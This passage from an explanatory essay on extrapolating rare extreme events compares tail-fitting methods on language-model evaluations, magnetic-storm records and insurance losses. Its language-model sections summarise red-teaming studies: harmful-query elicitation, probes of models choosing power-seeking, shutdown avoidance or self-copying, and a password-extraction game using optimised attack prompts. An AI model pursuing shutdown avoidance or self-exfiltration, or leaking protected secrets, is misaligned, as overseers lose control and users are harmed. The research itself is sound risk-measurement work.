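Both errors grow with distance from the point where the line is taken. With that point still at one in 1,000, if scores are normal, the baseline overstates the one-in-10-million frequency by a factor of 8 and the one-in-a-billion frequency by a factor of 56. If scores are logistic, it understates the one-in-10-million frequency by a factor of about 300 billion.

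Sampling noise makes the comparison less favourable to the line, because a slope estimated from ten scores can easily cause an error larger than the factor of 1.9. If a developer had strong independent reasons to believe the scores were normal out to one in 100,000, the baseline would be the better choice, because it uses all 1,000 scores. Such reasons are rare, since the sample contains almost no information that far out. The line is not a safe upper limit either, because it also understates the tail if the true ξ is positive.

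### A log-normal body with a Pareto tail

Some forecasters need the whole distribution. An insurer, for example, has to estimate both the cost of ordinary claims and the chance of a ruinous one. A spliced model uses one curve below a point t and another above it. Albrecher and Beirlant list several insurance models with a log-normal below t. If F is the log-normal's cumulative probability and a share π of the observations lie below t, a splice with a GPD has the survival function

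S(x) = 1 − π·F(x)/F(t) for x up to t, and

S(x) = (1 − π)·(1 + ξ(x − t)/σ)^(−1/ξ) for x above t.

Dividing by F(t) rescales the log-normal so that exactly the share π lies below t. Solving the second line for a survival probability of 1/n gives

Q(n) = t + (σ/ξ)·((n(1 − π))^ξ − 1).

This is the earlier GPD formula, with t as the threshold and 1 − π in place of k/m. If the forecaster fits the two parts separately, the log-normal has no effect on extreme quantiles. The log-normal improves forecasts that also depend on the bulk, such as the average claim or the yearly total.

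Jones and colleagues do something similar when they forecast the chance of at least one bad answer. They draw scores from the Gumbel-tail line for the top 1/m of the distribution, and at random from the observed sample for the rest. Because they don't fit a formula to the bulk, they avoid the misfit of a log-normal there.

Albrecher and Beirlant apply a splice to 1,500 liability claims. They place the join at the 50th largest claim, above which a Pareto tail with ξ = 0.67 fits well. With that shape, the size exceeded by one claim in 3,000 is about 22 times the size exceeded by one in 30. Below the join, they use a flexible mixture of simpler curves instead of a log-normal. They concede that joining two distributions may seem unnatural and that the choice of t is "somewhat arbitrary".

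The two curves usually meet at t with a visible jump in density. Requiring them to join smoothly removes the jump but links their parameters. Bee and Santi describe a version with a log-normal and an exact Pareto tail in which smoothness leaves only three free parameters. The share of observations in the tail then depends only on the product of the Pareto exponent and the log-normal's standard deviation on the log scale. It is 22% if the product is 1 and 2.7% if it is 2. The bulk of the data can therefore influence the tail exponent again, which fitting the tail separately was meant to prevent.

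With a mixture, the forecaster doesn't have to choose t. In a dynamic mixture, the weight moves gradually from the log-normal to the GPD as the observations get larger, but the formula contains an integral that the forecaster must compute numerically. Bee and Santi's model instead keeps the weights constant. Each loss comes from a log-normal with probability w and from a GPD starting at zero with probability 1 − w. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each loss came from each part and refitting both parts with those probabilities as weights. *A multivariate unsupervised lognormal-GPD mixture for dependent losses* (2026) extends the approach to several kinds of loss that tend to occur together.

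Far into the tail, the log-normal part of Bee and Santi's mixture contributes almost nothing, and

Q(n) ≈ (σ/ξ)·((n(1 − w))^ξ − 1).

For the mixture of insurance losses in the previous section, where w = 0.9, σ = 3.5 and ξ = 0.25, this puts the one-in-100,000 loss at 14 × (10,000^0.25 − 1) = 126. An insurer would have to estimate w, σ and ξ from the data. The GPD part starts at zero, so it also produces many small losses. A poor log-normal fit in the bulk can therefore still distort the estimated tail.

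## Tests on language models

The comparison so far between the baseline and the Gumbel-tail line has used invented scores with known tails. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison on real language models, with enough queries to see what happened at deployment scale. They fitted the baseline to every score in a test set and the line to the ten highest. They measured most errors in orders of magnitude, so a forecast off by a factor of 10 has an error of 1, and one off by a factor of 100 has an error of 2.

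| What they forecast | Baseline error | Gumbel-tail error |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: p of the most successful query | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 3.3 to 4.0 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad answer | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: p for the worst system prompt | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 4.1 | 1.0 |

The line did better in every row, although the baseline matched or beat it in a few of the finer comparisons.

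### The most successful misuse query

The misuse tests covered 19 topics, ten on dangerous chemicals and nine on biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then computed the elicitation probability p of one fixed harmful sentence per topic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which are the versions before they were trained to be assistants.

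Each topic's queries supplied separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Each method used only the test set to predict the highest p in the deployment set. The average errors of 2.4 and 1.7 correspond to factors of about 235 and 47. The absolute errors were below 0.02 because even the best query rarely produces a specific sentence.

A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the line's average error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

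The sizes of the test and the deployment also mattered.

| Test queries | Deployment queries | Baseline error | Gumbel-tail error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 2.61 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.26 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 2.54 | 1.43 |

With 100 test queries and 10,000 in deployment, the log-normal baseline was slightly more accurate than the line fitted to the ten highest scores. Those ten scores are the top tenth of a sample of 100, so the line was fitted partly to the bulk of the distribution. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest are the top hundredth. Averaged over all deployment sizes, going from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced the line's error by 0.68 and the baseline's by only 0.08.

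Ten times as much data should cut the sampling error in μ and σ by about two-thirds. The baseline hardly improved, so its main problem must have been the shape of the log-normal curve rather than sampling error.

The figures for large deployments rest on less evidence than those for small ones. A pool of 100,000 queries is enough for nine separate pairs of a 1,000-query test set and a 10,000-query deployment set, but for only one pair once the deployment set reaches 50,000 queries.

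Jones and colleagues also counted how often each forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives false reassurance. The baseline was too low in 72% of cases and the line in 34%, and the baseline's underestimates tended to be larger. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased, but the line forecasts Q(n) and the baseline forecasts the expected maximum. A perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time, and a perfect forecast of the expected maximum would be too low about 44% of the time for normal scores. Compared with perfect forecasts, the baseline was too low about 28 percentage points more often, and the line 29 points less often.

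Jones and colleagues also used the line to choose which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The choice was correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was correct 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts again tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation. The plotting-position bias described in the previous section would produce the same pattern.

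### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues switched to a score with higher values, the probability of a single key word given the harmful sentence up to that point. An attacker could exploit this probability directly only by writing the start of the model's answer. The researchers drew 1,000 random test sets per topic and set thresholds for this probability from 10% to 90%. They made a forecast only if fewer than one query in m crossed the threshold, where m is the size of the test.

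The baseline's average error was 3.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4,500, while the line's was 0.8, a factor of about 6. This gap is much wider than the gap for the worst query, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on quantile and frequency errors. But the two experiments used different scores, so their errors are not directly comparable.

Averaging each method's forecasts over the 1,000 test sets removed most of the sampling noise. This cut the line's error from 0.80 to 0.38, so about half of that error was noise. The baseline's error fell only from 3.66 to 3.45, so nearly all of it was systematic, and a developer could not have reduced it much by repeating the test.

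The baseline appeared to get worse with more data. Its error rose from 3.3 at 100 queries to 4.0 at 1,000. Part of the reason may be that a forecast from 100 queries was included if the behaviour was rarer than one in 100, while a forecast from 1,000 queries was included only if it was rarer than one in 1,000, which is further into the tail.

To test forecasts of aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues used the fixed harmful sentences again and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the pool. With 1,000 test queries, the baseline's error was 2.3 for the smallest deployments and 2.7 for the largest, while the line's error rose from 1.1 to 1.4.

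In the running example, the baseline's most accurate forecast was of aggregate risk, because fairly ordinary queries contributed most of it. In these tests, the baseline's error for aggregate risk was as large as its error for the worst query. This would be expected if a handful of queries accounted for most of the total risk, as happens when p varies over many orders of magnitude. The advantage of forecasting an aggregate therefore depends on how widely p is spread. However, Jones and colleagues found cases where aggregate risk was high although no single query had a high p.

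### Misaligned actions

A second group of experiments tested whether some system prompts make a model more inclined to misbehave, even without an attacker. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that developers usually give a model for their application. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, for fields such as sales and medicine and in various tones. They then gave the same model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned option under a given system prompt.

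Both methods were accurate for the worst system prompt on each question. The line's error was 0.06, a factor of about 1.14, and the baseline's was 0.12, a factor of 1.3. Many of these forecasts were easy because some prompt in the test set had already raised p above one half. On questions where none had, the errors rose to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. The baseline was too low in about nine out of ten cases with tests of 100 or 200 prompts, while the line was too low in about a quarter of cases overall.

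As in the misuse tests, the line was much more accurate than the log-normal baseline at forecasting how often a system prompt pushes p above one half, with an error of 1.0 against 4.1. Averaging over test sets halved the line's error but didn't reduce the baseline's, so unlucky samples don't explain the baseline's error. Jones and colleagues write that the baseline's error was unchanged, but their table shows it rising from 4.1 to 5.4. Averaging several forecasts of one quantity can't increase their mean absolute error, so the two figures presumably weight the questions differently.

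These results come from short synthetic questions with two options, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model might behave differently on open-ended tasks.

### Where the baseline kept up

The log-normal baseline did best when Jones and colleagues combined scores. They drew random sets of ten questions about the same kind of behaviour and, for each system prompt, took the mean, geometric mean or minimum of the ten probabilities. The baseline's average absolute error was 0.056, against 0.073 for the line. Measured in orders of magnitude, the line's error was still smaller, at 0.10 against 0.14 for the baseline.

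Combining scores may have helped the baseline because averages tend to be closer to normal than the scores being averaged. But the number of system prompts explains more of the result. With 100 system prompts, the absolute error averaged 0.057 for the baseline and 0.095 for the line. With 1,000, the averages were 0.056 and 0.055. The baseline did better in the smaller test because it was more stable with little data, and it lost that advantage when the line had more. Even in these tests on combined scores, the baseline was too low 80% of the time.

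In the most realistic misuse test, which used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues could not run the log-normal baseline because too many queries had a measured p of zero. The line's average error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for predicting that the highest p in deployment would equal the highest in the test. When deployment crossed p = 0.5 but the test had not, the line predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The maximum likelihood treatment of zeros described earlier could have supplied a log-normal baseline, but nobody has reported one. The evidence against the log-normal therefore comes from fixed sentences, single words and multiple-choice answers.

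### The curve or the data?

Jones and colleagues' line differs from the log-normal baseline in both the curve and the data used to fit it. We therefore can't tell from their experiments whether the line succeeds because its curve is better, because its fit leaves out the bulk of the data, or both.

A normal curve fitted to only the ten highest scores would separate them. The forecaster uses the same plotting positions as in the Gumbel-tail method but converts each to the matching z of a normal curve. Regressing the ten scores on their z values gives a slope and an intercept, which replace σ and μ in the baseline's formula for Q(n).

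The running example with logistic scores shows how much this control could matter. If the ten highest scores again have exactly the tail probabilities expected for their ranks, the regression gives σ = 0.83 and μ = −3.67. That curve fits the bulk badly, but the forecast does not depend on the bulk. The table gives the forecast p for one query in 100,000. The true value of p is 0.43.

| Curve | Fitted to all 1,000 scores | Fitted to the ten highest |
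|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.09 (the baseline) | 0.32 (the missing control) |
| Exponential tail | 0.43 (a logistic curve) | 0.43 (the Gumbel-tail line) |

Keeping the normal curve and changing only the data it is fitted to closes about 70% of the gap on the ψ scale. The effect on frequency is larger. For queries with p above 0.43, the true rate is one in 100,000. The baseline forecasts one in 9 billion, an error of nearly five orders of magnitude, while the normal curve fitted to the top ten forecasts one in 560,000, an error of less than one order of magnitude.

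A logistic curve fitted to all the scores also gives the right answer, but only because the example assumes logistic scores. A forecaster who doesn't know the true distribution can't count on picking the right curve, but can still discard the bulk of the scores before fitting.

The example has no sampling noise, and real tails may bend differently, so it can't establish what happened in Jones and colleagues' data. Neither they nor Schwarzer and Niekum, who studied the line's errors in more detail, ran the control. The baseline's error persisted under averaging, which is consistent with both explanations. If the control performed nearly as well as the line on the 19 topics, that would suggest the baseline's error comes mostly from letting ordinary queries determine the tail, rather than from the normal curve itself. Forecasters would have a strong reason to give up the normal curve altogether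 if the control did nearly as badly as the baseline.

### Three sources of error in the tail line

Schwarzer and Niekum asked what remains wrong after a forecaster switches to the line. They compared its forecast with the highest score in deployment and proved that, for large tests and smooth tails, the difference is approximately

forecast − highest score = rank noise + curvature − missing-kind gap.

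Rank noise arises because the rarity of the top test scores is unknown. In units of the tail's scale, its distribution is the same for every model and depends only on the number of scores in the fit, the plotting positions and the ratio of deployment size to test size. With ten scores and the plotting positions that Jones and colleagues used, the upward bias averages 0.8 times the tail's scale when the deployment is ten times the size of the test, and 2.3 times the scale when it is 1,000 times the size.

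Curvature, the error from a tail that is not exponential, depends on the model and can be positive or negative. For power-law and bounded tails the approximation fails, and the remaining error can be as large as the rank noise.

Fitting the line to more scores usually reduces the noise, but the fit then covers a longer, more curved stretch of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum saw both effects in real conversations when they raised the number of scores from ten to 500, with deployments ten times the size of the test. For the length of a model's replies, the average forecast went from too high to too low, closely following the prediction for a straight tail. For the average improbability of the words in a reply, the forecast went from 1.1 scales too high to 6.7 scales too high.

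The missing-kind gap arises when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test happened to lack. If that kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance of missing it in a test of m and meeting it in a deployment of n is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

If a kind of query makes up one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 queries but appear in a deployment of 100,000. All the test scores then describe the common kinds of query, while the worst deployment score may come from the rare one. Curvature is a reason to try another curve, but no curve can recover information about a kind of query missing from the test. The log-normal baseline and a generalized Pareto fit both have this weakness.

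Schwarzer and Niekum built a game to produce this gap. A system prompt contains a secret password that the model must not reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract it. About 0.3% of the user prompts end in text that a search algorithm optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, but a deployment of 891 almost always contains at least one. With a stricter system prompt that made leaks rare, the line's forecasts for four sizes of the open model Qwen3 were wrong by an average of four to six orders of magnitude.

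### Toxic prompts from real users

The gap in the password game was deliberate, so Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the line on 85,601 real prompts. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and were all labeled toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive words. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

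The line's forecasts were too low for every model. With tests of 44 prompts, the highest probability in deployment was typically between 5 times the forecast (for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters) and 246 times (for the one with 27 billion), and the median across the eleven models was 28 times. The error showed no consistent trend with model size. These factors are from the deployment size where each model's median error was worst, so they overstate the typical error. The forecasts were low even though rank noise raises them on average, so the tails must have been unfavourable enough to outweigh that effect.

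Jones and colleagues had found the opposite bias, with the line too low in only a third of misuse forecasts. The prompts might explain the difference. One model wrote all of their queries on a topic from the same instructions, while WildChat's users made many different requests, which leaves more room for rare kinds of prompt. The size of the test might also explain it, because ten scores are almost a quarter of a sample of 44. The line therefore followed the bulk of the scores even more than in the tests of 100 queries where it only tied with the baseline.

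Further measurements by Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that test size matters. They used the smallest Qwen3 model to score a larger set of flagged or toxic conversations by a similar offensive-word probability, and kept the deployment ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was 2.5 scales too low with tests of 1,000 prompts, 0.4 too high with 5,000, and 3.4 too high with 25,000. A tail that is heavy at first and flattens out further up would produce this reversal.

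For three other scores (the length of a reply, its average improbability per word, and the toxicity rating a classifier gave it), the line was also too high on average with tests of 5,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these scores have an upper limit and that the line continues past it, but their checks were inconclusive. The line can be wrong in either direction, and the direction can change with the size of the test, even for the same model and kind of score.

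### Changing the model instead of the curve

If the test lacks the dangerous kind of input, a better curve won't help, so Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model. They fine-tuned it to make the line's forecasts accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and minimised the squared forecast error.

This kind of training can improve forecasts by making the model more dangerous, because a forecast that is too low becomes accurate if the model behaves worse on ordinary prompts. In an early version without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking an unseen password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score, although changes made for one prompt could still affect another.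 In the password game, the full method reduced the squared error on unseen passwords by a factor of about 60. Simply training the model to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

On the toxic prompts, the same method made the models answer ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept 79 of 80 ordinary answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The developer must score a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, so the approach is useful mainly when later forecasts must rely on small tests. In the password game, the training also improved forecasts from a generalized Pareto fit, but Schwarzer and Niekum did not check whether it would improve forecasts from a log-normal baseline.

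### When a normality assumption overstates the risk

Work on extrapolating rare outputs began with the narrower problem of estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token, a word or piece of a word, would be one particular token when the input is random. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). A model gives every possible token a score called a logit, and its top choice is the token with the highest logit. The simplest extrapolation assumes that the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens is normally distributed, and calculates how often that difference would be above zero. This resembles the log-normal baseline because it fits a curve to ordinary inputs and takes the estimate from the curve's tail.

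Wu and Hilton also developed a more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, which uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. The method rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then splits each one into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. Combining every such part with every remainder turns a thousand real activations into a million artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target.

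This recombination is valid if the parts and the remainders are independent. Lack of correlation guarantees independence when activations are jointly normal, but real activations have heavy tails and extreme outliers, so there is no such guarantee. Some artificial activations may therefore combine a strong push towards the target with a remainder that never occurs with it in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the method again on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which uses three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. The reference probabilities come from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and the test covers tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Quadratic logit decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest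 tokens. Methods that searched for inputs producing the target token often found none and gave estimates of zero.

A normality assumption can thus overstate a tail as well as understate it. But the assumption tested here is about how the parts of an activation relate to each other, whereas the log-normal baseline assumes a shape for the tail of a single score. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a log-normal forecast of elicitation scores to overstate the tail.

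Parulekar and Liu compared quadratic logit decomposition with a method of their own, which approaches the target in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. The new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and on the two-layer model the result depended on the exact measure. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because of its upward bias.

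The staged method needs an assumption about how activations are distributed, and Parulekar and Liu tried both a normal distribution and the heavier-tailed Student's t. In matched settings, the normal version's error score was typically about five times as high as the Student's t version's. The benchmark's reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, though. A token with a true probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so chance alone makes its measured frequency uncertain by about half.

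## Records of storms, losses and attacks

Jones and colleagues could check a forecast for 90,000 queries by scoring that many queries. Most forecasts of disasters and ruinous losses are never tested against outcomes, because nobody can observe a few thousand years of storms. Historical records are still useful, because researchers have applied different curves to much the same data and the results can be compared.

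### Eight forecasts from one storm record

Every hour since 1957, the magnetic-storm index Dst has measured how much the Earth's magnetic field weakens near the equator, averaged over four observatories. Storm values are negative but are given here without the minus sign, so a higher value means a stronger storm. The strongest storm in the record, in March 1989, reached 589 nanotesla (nT) and blacked out Québec. Most researchers ask how often a storm would exceed 850 nT, which is a common estimate for the Carrington event of 1859 and 44% above the highest value in the data.

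Riley (2012), in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events*, fitted a power law. Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, fitted both a power law and a log-normal. Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, fitted a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), with a power law for comparison, and later published a revised GPD estimate with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The log-normal forecast of 1.13 storms per century, described at the start, comes from *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics*. Cliver and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme solar events*, list a second log-normal forecast from that study, made with a different fitting method.

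The published figures are a mix of rates, waiting times and probabilities. If storms arrive independently at r per century, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−r/10), so a rate of 1.13 per century gives a 10.7% chance per decade. The table gives every forecast as a chance per decade.

| Forecast | Data | Chance per decade of a storm above 850 nT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, Roodman | 1957–2014, storms above 120 nT | 17.6% | 9.4–31.8% |
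| Power law, Riley | Dst record | 12% | none |
| Power law, Riley and Love | Dst record to 2016 | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| Log-normal by maximum likelihood, *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* | 1957–2012 | 10.7% | 4.1–21.4% |
| Log-normal by weighted least squares, same study | 1957–2012 | 3.5% | – |
| Log-normal, Riley and Love | Dst record to 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
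| GPD, Roodman | 1957–2014, storms above 150 nT | 0.33% | 0.0–4.0% |
| GPD revised, Open Philanthropy | as above | 0.70% | 0.0–11.6% |

Riley and Love fitted both curves, and their log-normal estimate of 3.0% was less than a third of their power-law estimate. But it was nine times Roodman's original GPD estimate and four times the revised one. The log-normal therefore understates the risk relative to the power law but overstates it relative to the GPD.

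The starting date of the data and the fitting method also affect the forecast. Cliver and colleagues list two power-law waiting times from Riley and Love, 49 years for data starting in 1957 and 97 years for data starting in 1964. Leaving out seven years of a sixty-year record therefore halved the forecast frequency. The two log-normal forecasts from 1957–2012 use the same storms, but maximum likelihood gives a waiting time of 88 years and weighted least squares gives 278. The 88-year forecast implies a slightly higher storm frequency than Riley and Love's 97-year power-law forecast.

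The revised GPD interval contains the central estimate of every log-normal fit in the table, as well as Riley and Love's power-law estimate. The Dst record alone is compatible with both a 1% and a 10% chance per decade.

### Why the power law came out highest

Strong hourly readings come in runs, so an extreme-value fit that treats successive hours as independent would overstate its sample size. In the full report, *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (2015), Roodman notes that the 121 hourly readings above 280 nT up to 2001 belong to only 26 storms. He therefore merged readings above 100 nT into one storm if less than 48 hours separated them, which left 373 storms.

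On a log-log plot, these storms follow a straight line, as a power law would, up to about 300 nT and then bend downwards. Only about a tenth of them exceed 250 nT, so moderate storms mostly determine the slope of a power law fitted to everything above 120 nT, and the fitted line passes above the strongest storms. The log-normal baseline has the same fault, since ordinary observations determine its tail, but here the fault makes the forecast too high for the strongest storms in the data. At 850 nT, Roodman's power law gives one storm in 334, and the GPD gives one in 19,400.

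Parrott (2015), in *A second look*, found a clearer example in Riley's work on coronal mass ejections, the clouds of magnetised gas from the Sun that cause these storms. A power law fitted to ejections faster than 700 kilometres per second gave an 85% chance per decade of one like the 1859 ejection. Riley rejected this as not credible and fitted only ejections faster than 2,000 kilometres per second, which lowered the figure to 12%. Parrott objected that Riley had no good reason to trust the method at one threshold after it had failed at another. The higher threshold is easier to defend because the fit should describe the tail, but it leaves only a few dozen ejections. Parrott also tried to reproduce Riley's 12% for Dst and got either 16% or 27%, depending on how one reads Riley's description.

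The GPD gives a low forecast because the 134 storms above 150 nT have an estimated shape ξ of 0.054, which makes the tail close to exponential. Roodman considers this fit better grounded in theory, and it follows the strongest recorded storms more closely than the power law. But switching to a version of the index from which the US Geological Survey had removed regular cycles cut the central estimate from 0.33% to 0.001% per decade, while the top of the interval rose only from 4.0% to 4.1%.

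The original interval was also too narrow. For the update, Roodman generated millions of artificial data sets and counted how often each method's 95% interval for the 100-year storm contained the true value. Most methods' intervals contained it only 85–90% of the time. Intervals from an older method based on likelihood ratios contained it about 95% of the time, and using that method raised the upper limit for the Carrington-size storm from 4.0% to 11.6%. That upper limit is more informative than the central estimate for decisions about protecting power grids.

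### The same disagreement in nanotesla

Forecasts of the 100-year storm's intensity differ much less than the forecasts of frequency. Love (2019), in *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities*, fitted four distributions to the strongest storms of 1957–2016: a log-normal, a log-normal with an upper limit, a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) and a generalized extreme value distribution. All four fitted well, and standard tests did not clearly favor any of them.

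| Curve | Data | 100-year storm |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal with an upper limit | 1957–2016, storms above 283 nT | 542 nT |
| Generalized extreme value | 1957–2016 | 591 nT |
| Log-normal, weighted least squares | 1957–2012 | about 690 nT |
| Power law | 1957–2016 | 774 nT |
| Log-normal, maximum likelihood | 1957–2012 | 880 nT |

The 690 is interpolated between two of the waiting times that Cliver and colleagues list, and they also report the power-law value. The highest forecast in this table is only 1.6 times the lowest, but the forecast frequencies of storms above 850 nT differ by a factor of more than 50. Real forecasts therefore also show the gap between quantile errors and frequency errors that was worked out earlier for invented scores.

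The first two rows differ by 9%, though one uses a form of log-normal and the other an extreme-value curve. The two ordinary log-normals differ by about 28%. In this record, how a forecaster fits the curve can matter more than which family it belongs to. This somewhat supports the suspicion, raised by the language-model tests, that a log-normal does better when it is fitted only to high observations. The comparison is imperfect because the upper limit gives Love's curve an extra parameter that bends the tail down.

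The 1989 storm reached 589 nT, but this does not by itself show that the 542 nT forecast failed, because a 60-year record has a 45% chance of containing at least one storm stronger than the 100-year storm. Roodman's GPD fit gives the 1989 storm a return period of 99 years, with a 95% interval from 16 to 605 years.

Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, used a longer record, reconstructing the strongest storms back to 1902, and got a somewhat higher estimate for the 100-year storm of 663 nT, with a 68% interval from 497 to 694. The study capped its curve at 2,500 nT on physical grounds. Again, three different curves fit the data well, and tests could not distinguish between them.

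### Checking the forecasts against older storms

Storms before 1957 give a rough check, since most of the forecasts did not use them. Cliver and colleagues conclude that the storms of 1859, 1872 and 1921 all appear to have exceeded 845 nT. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) also ranks these three as the largest in the observational record, with estimates of about 949 nT for 1859, 907 nT for 1921 and a conservative minimum of 834 nT for 1872.

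The table shows how surprising three such storms in 160 years would be under each forecast, assuming that storms arrive independently at a constant rate. The last column leaves out the 1859 storm, because starting the period with a famous storm makes such storms look more frequent than they are. Roodman makes this objection to an earlier study that began its count in 1859.

| Forecast | Expected storms in 160 years | Chance of three or more | Chance of two or more |
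|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, maximum likelihood | 1.8 | 27% | 54% |
| Power law, Riley and Love | 1.7 | 25% | 52% |
| Log-normal, Riley and Love | 0.5 | 1.3% | 9% |
| GPD revised, Open Philanthropy | 0.1 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 170 |

On this evidence, the central GPD estimate is too low. The log-normal estimate of 3.0% also looks low, though less clearly, and the two highest forecasts in the table fit the history well. The top of the revised GPD interval, 11.6% per decade, would also fit, since it implies about a 32% chance of three or more storms in 160 years.

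The check depends on the accuracy of the old measurements. The values for 1859 and 1872 each come from a single observatory, and published estimates for 1859 range from 625 to 1,760 nT. Love and colleagues (2024) estimate 866 nT for 1859 when they exclude the most extreme reading, with a 68% interval from 768 to 977 nT, and conclude that the frequency of such storms is very uncertain. The forecast also depends on the threshold. Raising it from 850 to 949 nT lowers the maximum likelihood log-normal's rate from 1.13 storms per century to about 0.8.

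If the three storms really were that strong, Cliver and colleagues suggest that a power law may be the better curve, or that 1957–2016 is too short a period to represent the Sun's behaviour. They also describe how, in the very strongest storms, electric currents associated with the aurora move so far towards the equator that they affect the low-latitude observatories. These storms would then belong partly to a different population from ordinary ones, and no curve fitted to weaker storms could account for the extra strength. However, the Earth's magnetic field may be unable to sustain a storm much stronger than 2,500 nT, in which case any curve without an upper limit eventually overstates the tail.

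A forecaster can also count events instead of fitting a curve. Roodman's report describes a 2012 analysis by Love that counted one Carrington-size storm in 153 years. The resulting estimate was a 6.3% chance per decade, with an interval of about 95% from 0.0% to 23.0%. That interval contains the central estimate of every forecast in the first table, which shows how uncertain a rate estimated from one event is.

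*The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* (Elvidge and Themens, 2024) uses extreme value theory to estimate that a storm as strong as that one should occur once in 12.5 years, but one as long only once in 41 years. A tail forecast therefore also depends on how storms are measured. Dst is an imperfect measure of damage to power grids, because that damage depends on how quickly the magnetic field changes from minute to minute.

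### Fire claims

Insurers have far more data than storm researchers, but still have few records of the largest losses. *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) analyses 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than a million kroner, adjusted for inflation, from 1980 to 1990. In its example, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) agrees to pay the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. Only six losses in the eleven years fell in that range.

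McNeil fitted a log-normal to all the losses, allowing for the missing ones below a million, as Luo and colleagues recommend for banks. The curve looked reasonable on a histogram of the logarithms. McNeil adds that one cannot tell from the histogram whether the curve fits the largest losses, and warns that a single curve chosen for its overall fit may be unsuitable for pricing this kind of contract.

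The reinsurer needs both kinds of tail forecast. Deciding how high the lower limit must be, so that claims stay rare, requires a quantile. Setting the price requires tail frequencies across the whole range, since the expected payment per loss is

∫ S(x) dx, from x = 50 to x = 200.

This integral is less sensitive to the tail than the frequency of losses above a single very high threshold is. Suppose two forecasters agree on S(50) but extend it with different power laws, one with ξ = 1/2 and the other with ξ = 2/3. Their expected payments are 37.5 × S(50) and 50 × S(50) million kroner, so the second is a third higher. But the second forecaster expects losses above 200 million twice as often, and losses above 2 billion more than six times as often. A curve that is good enough for pricing this contract could therefore be badly wrong about how often a loss large enough to bankrupt the insurer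 would occur.

McNeil calls the log-normal "medium tailed" because it belongs to the Gumbel class. Researchers in other fields label it differently, so the label alone doesn't show whether a study found the log-normal's tail too light or too heavy.

### Bank losses

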